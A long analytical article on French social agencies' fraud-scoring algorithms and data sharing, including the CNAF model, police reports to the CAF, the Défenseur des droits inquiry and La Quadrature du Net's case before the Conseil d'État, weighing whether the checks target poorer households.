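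The same witness said that inspectors on a home visit may write down the number plates of cars parked outside and ask the police who owns them. They do this to check whether someone who claims to live alone has a partner, whose income would count in the household's benefit calculation. Most people checked this way are women.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. The protocols that govern the exchanges, which LQDN has published, and the public laws behind them allow agencies to share information very freely. The claims about phone calls and number plates rest on the former inspector's account. It is plausible, and he or she was in a position to know, but one person's account cannot establish how common the practice is across the country. Official records might not settle the question either, because they could show the formal transmission but not the call that preceded it.

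LQDN also argues that police reports particularly affect young people from ethnic minorities and residents of working-class neighbourhoods, but its November article gives no figures for this. As an example of political misuse, it cites a case from its 2025 research in which the police arrested *gilets jaunes* ("yellow vest" protesters) at a demonstration and then asked the CAF to check them. The case shows that police can use the procedure against demonstrators, but not how often they do.

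### The official case, and the challenge in court

The official argument for sharing information begins with the scale of fraud. The HCFiPS estimated fraud against the CAF at €3.87 billion in 2024, and the CNAF detected €508.8 million in 2025, about an eighth of that. Someone who uses a stolen identity or false papers may deceive several agencies at once, and each agency sees only its own part of the fraud. The Défenseur des droits, often critical of the checks, accepts that specialised tools against complex fraud have become indispensable and notes that identity theft directly harms benefit recipients. The Conseil constitutionnel has recognised the fight against benefit fraud as an objective of constitutional value. The agencies add that a report from another body never leads automatically to a finding of fraud, because staff re-examine the file and hear the person's side.

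This is a good argument for passing on evidence of fraud, but it is less convincing for reports based on suspicion alone. None of the official figures show how often police reports turn out to be right, and a count of successful checks would not be enough to show that the reports are useful. In the random sample behind the CAF's new model, 18% of files contained a sizeable overpayment, so close to one check in five could produce a debt even if the police chose names at random or reported people they disliked. The CAF would have to show that checks based on police reports have a clearly higher success rate.

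LQDN's legal challenge has two parts. The first is against the protocols, which the interministerial anti-fraud mission (MICAF) initiated. La Quadrature du Net argues that they regulate nothing and leave the agencies free to exchange whatever they like, although the GDPR applies because the information is personal data. The second part is a *question prioritaire de constitutionnalité*, a procedure for contesting a law that is already in force. It concerns two articles of the social security code:

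- Article L. 114-16 lets the judicial authorities pass on to social agencies any indication of fraud that they come across in any judicial proceedings.
- Article L. 114-16-1 lets the agencies exchange "all information and all documents useful" for finding fraud.

The challenge to the articles matters more. If LQDN won only against the protocols, the government could write stricter ones under the same articles. A win against the articles would leave the exchanges without a legal basis until parliament passed a narrower law.

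The breadth of the articles is a problem because police files also contain information about victims. A woman who reports a violent partner may have to describe who lives in her home and who pays for what. An inspector checking whether she lives alone would consider all this "useful".

An article of the government's anti-fraud bill would put criminal-law information into the RNCPS, a register that the social agencies share. The deputy Martine Froger opposed the article in committee at the Assemblée nationale, arguing that the register was meant to help people obtain their rights, not to fight fraud.

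## Does the evidence show that these systems target the poor?

In its January 2026 statement on the court case against the CAF model, La Quadrature du Net (2026) wrote that the algorithm "deliberately targets the most disadvantaged". The group argues that agencies collect data to pay benefits and then reuse it for checks. It says their models give higher scores to people with low or unstable incomes, so inspectors check those people more often. It also argues that automation removes the cost that once limited the number of checks.

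The reuse of data is easy to document. The national income database behind the CAF's pre-filled declarations was originally meant to pay benefits more reliably and spare people paperwork. According to the Défenseur des droits, there are now plans to use it for checks and to fight fraud too. The CNAF also told the Défenseur that data from platforms such as Airbnb, Le Bon Coin and Vinted helps identify new targets.

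The CNAM's checks on people with C2S, the health cover for people on low incomes, are the best example of cheap, automated checking. An algorithm selects most of the people checked. The fund then asks their banks for twelve months of statements for every member of the household. Software sends the requests in bulk, calculates the gap between declared income and the income on the statements, and proposes what to do next. Under a government circular, funds should ask the person first and approach the bank only if the answer is missing, incomplete or doubtful, unless asking would compromise a fraud investigation. The Défenseur des droits found that the CNAM always starts with the bank.

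These checks find an anomaly in about 8% of cases, so for every household with an anomaly, the fund reads a year of bank statements from roughly eleven households without one. An inspector working by hand would have good reason to look only when something seemed wrong. C2S covers only people on low incomes, so the algorithm can select only them, whatever variables it uses.

"Targeting the poor" can mean several things, though, and they need different evidence.

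| Claim | What would establish it |
|---|---|
| Unequal selection: agencies check poorer people more often | Rates of checks, or scores, broken down by income or type of benefit |
| Unlawful discrimination: the difference in treatment breaks the law | A characteristic the law protects, a disadvantage for people who have it, and no adequate justification |
| Deliberate targeting: an agency sets out to check people because they are poor | Instructions, minutes or design decisions that reveal this purpose |

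### Why poorer households get higher scores

Unequal selection is well documented at the CAF. The published weights raise the score of households on larger, income-tested benefits and lower it for those with high incomes. According to the Défenseur des droits, the model accounted for nearly 52% of on-site checks, which are among the most intrusive, in 2024. The CNAF's press kit gives a slightly lower figure. There is much less evidence for France Travail, which has not released its model's weights, and for the pension and farm funds.

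Much of the inequality comes from the benefits themselves. A couple with two steady salaries and a small family allowance has little to report from year to year. Someone on the in-work benefit whose hours change every month has to declare their income each quarter, and each change alters what they should receive. They have more chances than the couple to make a mistake, even if they are just as honest and careful.

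The CNAF's choice of what to predict adds to the effect. The model looks for overpayments of at least €600 over six months, an average of €100 a month. A household that receives €800 a month can reach that threshold with a modest error, but one that receives €80 can't reach it whatever errors it makes. Since the larger payments mostly go to poorer households, a model that predicts these overpayments well will tend to give poorer households higher scores.

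Suppose an agency has 2,000 claimants. Half have variable incomes and a 10% overpayment rate, and half have stable incomes and a 2% rate. The agency can carry out 500 checks, and it picks people at random within each group.

| Checks on variable / stable incomes | Overpayments found | People checked who were not overpaid | Chance of a check, variable / stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 / 0 | 50 | 450 | 50% / 0% |
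| 400 / 100 | 42 | 458 | 40% / 10% |
| 250 / 250 | 30 | 470 | 25% / 25% |

If the agency checks only people with variable incomes, it finds 50 overpayments, against 30 if it splits the checks evenly between people with variable and stable incomes. An agency that cares only about results will therefore check only the first group, even though 90% of the people in it have been paid correctly. The number of people checked for nothing is similar under both policies: 450 if the agency checks only variable incomes and 470 if it splits the checks. But under the first policy all 450 have variable incomes, and overpaid people with stable incomes are never checked.

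The example also shows how a ranking exaggerates a difference. People with variable incomes are five times as likely to have been overpaid, which might justify checking them more often, perhaps even five times as often. But an agency that works down the list until it runs out of staff checks only them. The CAF's practice is less extreme, because its score uses more than one characteristic and its staff also find cases in other ways.

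Past checks can then distort the next model. If the agency in the example made all 500 checks on people with variable incomes, a model trained on the results could not learn that 2% of people with stable incomes had been overpaid. If the developers also treated every unchecked file as correct, the model would learn that this rate was zero, and the agency would again send its inspectors to people with variable incomes. The CNAF avoids this loop by training on randomly chosen files. France Travail has less protection against it because it trained its job-search model on past checks. But a random sample doesn't correct for the choice of target. The CNAF could measure overpayments above €600 perfectly and still check mostly poorer households, because most of those overpayments go to them.

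### The agencies' defence

The efficiency argument is stronger than its critics sometimes admit. With an even split, the agency in the example would need about 833 checks instead of 500 to find 50 overpayments, and it would check 783 people who had not been overpaid instead of 450. Getting the same result with fewer checks means less intrusion overall and less public money lost. The Défenseur des droits accepts that the system depends on people trusting it to pay the right amounts, and cites a survey in which three-quarters of French people thought that many recipients were not entitled to their benefits. The Cour des comptes has urged the agencies to use more data mining, and the public council HCFiPS has called it a major advance.

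Figures from the HCFiPS also help LQDN's case. The council attributes about 36% of social fraud to people insured by the system, including benefit recipients, and 52% to companies and the self-employed. It notes that this differs considerably from the usual picture of social fraud as just fraud involving the RSA or residence in France. Its estimate for all social fraud in 2025 is €14 billion, compared with €80 billion to €120 billion for tax fraud. The size of the fraud problem therefore can't by itself explain why so much of the effort goes into scoring benefit recipients, though the figures don't show that businesses escape checks, since other bodies collect contributions and taxes.

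In its second defence, the CAF correctly says that checks also benefit claimants, because inspectors find underpayments as well. In 2022 it recorded €985 million of overpayments and €378 million that it owed to claimants, or €38 for every €100 overpaid. It detected €351 million of fraud that year. Even if all of that fraud was part of the overpayments, about 64% of the overpaid money involved no detected fraud, so the checks mostly correct errors, in both overpayments and underpayments.

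But the score is a poor tool for finding underpayments. According to the Défenseur des droits, the CNAF's original aim was to fight fraud, and it gradually added the aim of finding money owed to claimants. Yet both the 2018 model and its 2026 replacement predict only overpayments. A household that has missed out on €200 a month for a year will rise in the ranking only if it resembles households that have been overpaid. The CNAF could train a second model on the underpayments in the same random sample, which would be a simple way to show that it takes finding them as seriously as fighting fraud.

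The agencies also stress that a person decides, but the CNAF's national instructions require a full check of every file that the algorithm selects. The files with the highest scores get an on-site check, and the others get a check of documents. Local managers have some freedom over on-site checks, but they work towards annual financial targets set by the CNAF, which gives them a reason to prefer the files most likely to yield a large sum. They don't report their choices to the CNAF, so it cannot easily tell whether their judgment corrects the model's bias or adds to it.

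Members of the CNAF's ethics committee also had concerns. They recorded in the notes of a November 2025 working group (Cnaf, 2025) that the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation, had called since 2017 for an end to such targeting models. That would mean choosing people at random or, at the least, justifying the targeting very rigorously. The members thought a debate about random checks would be hard to avoid, and called the staff's discretion a central question.

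Random selection would be somewhat less efficient for the CAF, but nearly one file in five in the new model's random sample still contained a sizeable overpayment. A fund could also combine the methods. In the middle row of the example, moving a fifth of the checks to people with stable incomes loses 8 of the 50 overpayments.

### What the Defender of Rights found

In its April 2026 inquiry, the Défenseur des droits objects to how agencies choose people for checks and to what happens afterwards, though it does not dispute that agencies may check claims. It concludes that over-targeting leads to excessive checks on certain groups. The agencies argue that the differences in treatment are necessary and appropriate, but the Défenseur describes their case as approximate and their evaluation of the effects on the people selected as deficient. The Conseil économique, social et environnemental, an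 assembly that advises the government, had already observed that checks weigh more heavily on the most precarious people.

The consequences of a check, as the authority describes them, make unequal selection more serious. If a fund classifies an overpayment as fraud, the recipient can face a penalty and a stricter repayment plan. The fund can also refuse to cancel any of the debt, and the usual two-year limit on recovering money no longer applies. Fraud requires intent, but the Défenseur found that the rules do not clearly distinguish it from error and that funds sometimes label unintentional mistakes as fraud. CAF fraud teams rely heavily on the inspector's findings and rarely question them when a case reaches the fraud committee. If two people make the same honest mistake, the one whose score leads to a check is more likely to be treated as a fraudster.

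Checks may also discourage people from claiming benefits. The authority cites estimates that 34% of people entitled to the RSA do not receive it, and that the figure is 50% for the minimum pension for older people. It argues that the stigma attached to fraud is one of the obstacles to claiming. The figures don't measure how much stigma contributes, because people also fail to claim when they don't know about a benefit or find the forms too difficult.

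Its recommendations include several that would change how checks work:

- The CNAF should keep recipients informed throughout a check, and give people checked on documents as much information as those who get a visit.
- All the agencies should state in their decisions when they have used an algorithm.
- The labour ministry should regulate requests for bank data strictly, so that everyone affected is told and can challenge the request.
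- The CNAM should revise its C2S procedure so that it no longer goes to the bank first.
- Agencies should warn people that inspectors may look at their social media.

The last of these came partly from a visit to a pension office. A woman accused of hiding a civil partnership had to explain photos her daughter had posted and comments other people had left on her own posts.

The CNAM and the MSA's national fund say the legal duty to mention an algorithm does not apply to them, while the CNAF and the CNAV have been slow to carry it out. The Défenseur cites a recent judgment in which the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, held that the duty applies when an algorithm is the basis of an individual decision "in whole or in part". The remaining dispute is whether choosing someone for a check counts as a decision. The Défenseur considers that the duty applies whenever an algorithm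 helped to select the file.

### Did the CNAF mean to target the poor?

LQDN's word "deliberately" is the hardest part of its claim to prove. Evidence of intent might be an instruction to target RSA recipients because they are poor, or a record of statisticians rejecting an equally accurate model that would have spread the checks more evenly. The meeting minutes and discarded variables that LQDN requested in 2022 could contain such evidence, but none has come to light so far.

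There is better evidence that the CNAF knew about the effect and accepted it. According to La Quadrature du Net (2026), the CNAF's 2025 study of who gets high scores covered both the old and new models and recognised the algorithm's discriminatory effects. The CNAF therefore had an analysis of the new model before it began using it, and it kept economic circumstances among the variables while leaving out sex and nationality. It said its aim was to find overpayments, and the design is consistent with that. An agency deserves criticism for knowingly accepting a burden on poor people, but that is a different charge from setting out to burden them. LQDN doesn't need to prove intent to win in court, because indirect discrimination doesn't require it.

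### The case before the Conseil d'État

Fifteen organisations, led by La Quadrature du Net, brought the case on 15 October 2024. They included Amnesty International France, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, the disability association APF France handicap and a national movement of unemployed people. According to a later brief from La Quadrature du Net, they are asking the court to annul an implicit decision of 16 September 2024 by the CNAF's director. French law treats an administration's silence as a decision, usually a refusal. Their wider aim is a ban on the scoring algorithm.

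The claimants' data protection argument concerns scale as well as automation, because they consider it disproportionate to use everyone's data in this way. The CNAF calculates more than 13 million scores a month, but its figures imply that the model led to fewer than 315,000 checks in 2024. Even if each check concerned a different household, that is at most about 2.4% of the households scored. The CNAF could fairly answer that a score nobody acts on does little harm, but it would still have to explain why it needs to score everyone every month.

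The claimants also rely on article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they have legal effects or affect a person in a similarly significant way. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice weakened the CNAF's defence that a score is not a decision. Ruling against the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives the score draws strongly on it. The instruction to check every selected file brings the CAF's document checks close to that description. But a check is not the same as a refused loan, and the claimants also have to show that being selected affects people significantly enough for article 22 to apply.

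The claimants argue that the model discriminates both directly, by treating people worse because of a protected characteristic, and indirectly, by using apparently neutral criteria that put protected groups at a disadvantage. They describe the targeting of single-parent families as direct sex discrimination. This is an ambitious argument, since a single father with the same file as a single mother would get the same score. Indirect discrimination fits the facts better, because most single parents are women. An agency can defend a neutral criterion with this effect if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Preventing overpayments is clearly a legitimate aim, so the dispute will probably be about whether the criteria are necessary. The CNAF's case would be stronger if it could show how many overpayments a model that relied less on economic circumstances would miss.

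The Défenseur des droits sent the court an opinion in October 2025, which La Quadrature du Net says confirmed serious discrimination in the algorithm. In January 2026, ten more organisations joined the case, including the trade union confederation CGT, European Digital Rights and AlgorithmWatch. La Quadrature du Net calls them new plaintiffs but also lists them as interveners (La Quadrature du Net, 2026), meaning that they support a case brought by the original fifteen. Its legal officer, Bastien Le Querrec, argued that the mix of French and European organisations was a reason for the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, whose interpretation would apply in every member state.

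The challenged decision dates from when the CNAF used its 2018 model. The CNAF has since replaced that model, so a ruling limited to it might change little in practice. To try to prevent this, the claimants rely on the 2025 study, which covers both versions, and argue as a fallback that the decision became unlawful after the CNAF made it.

The Conseil d'État told the parties that the written phase would close at the end of January 2026, and LQDN expected a public hearing that spring. No ruling appears to have been published by early December 2026. A referral to the EU's Court of Justice would further delay the final judgment, and the CAF could keep using its new model in the meantime unless a court ordered it to stop.
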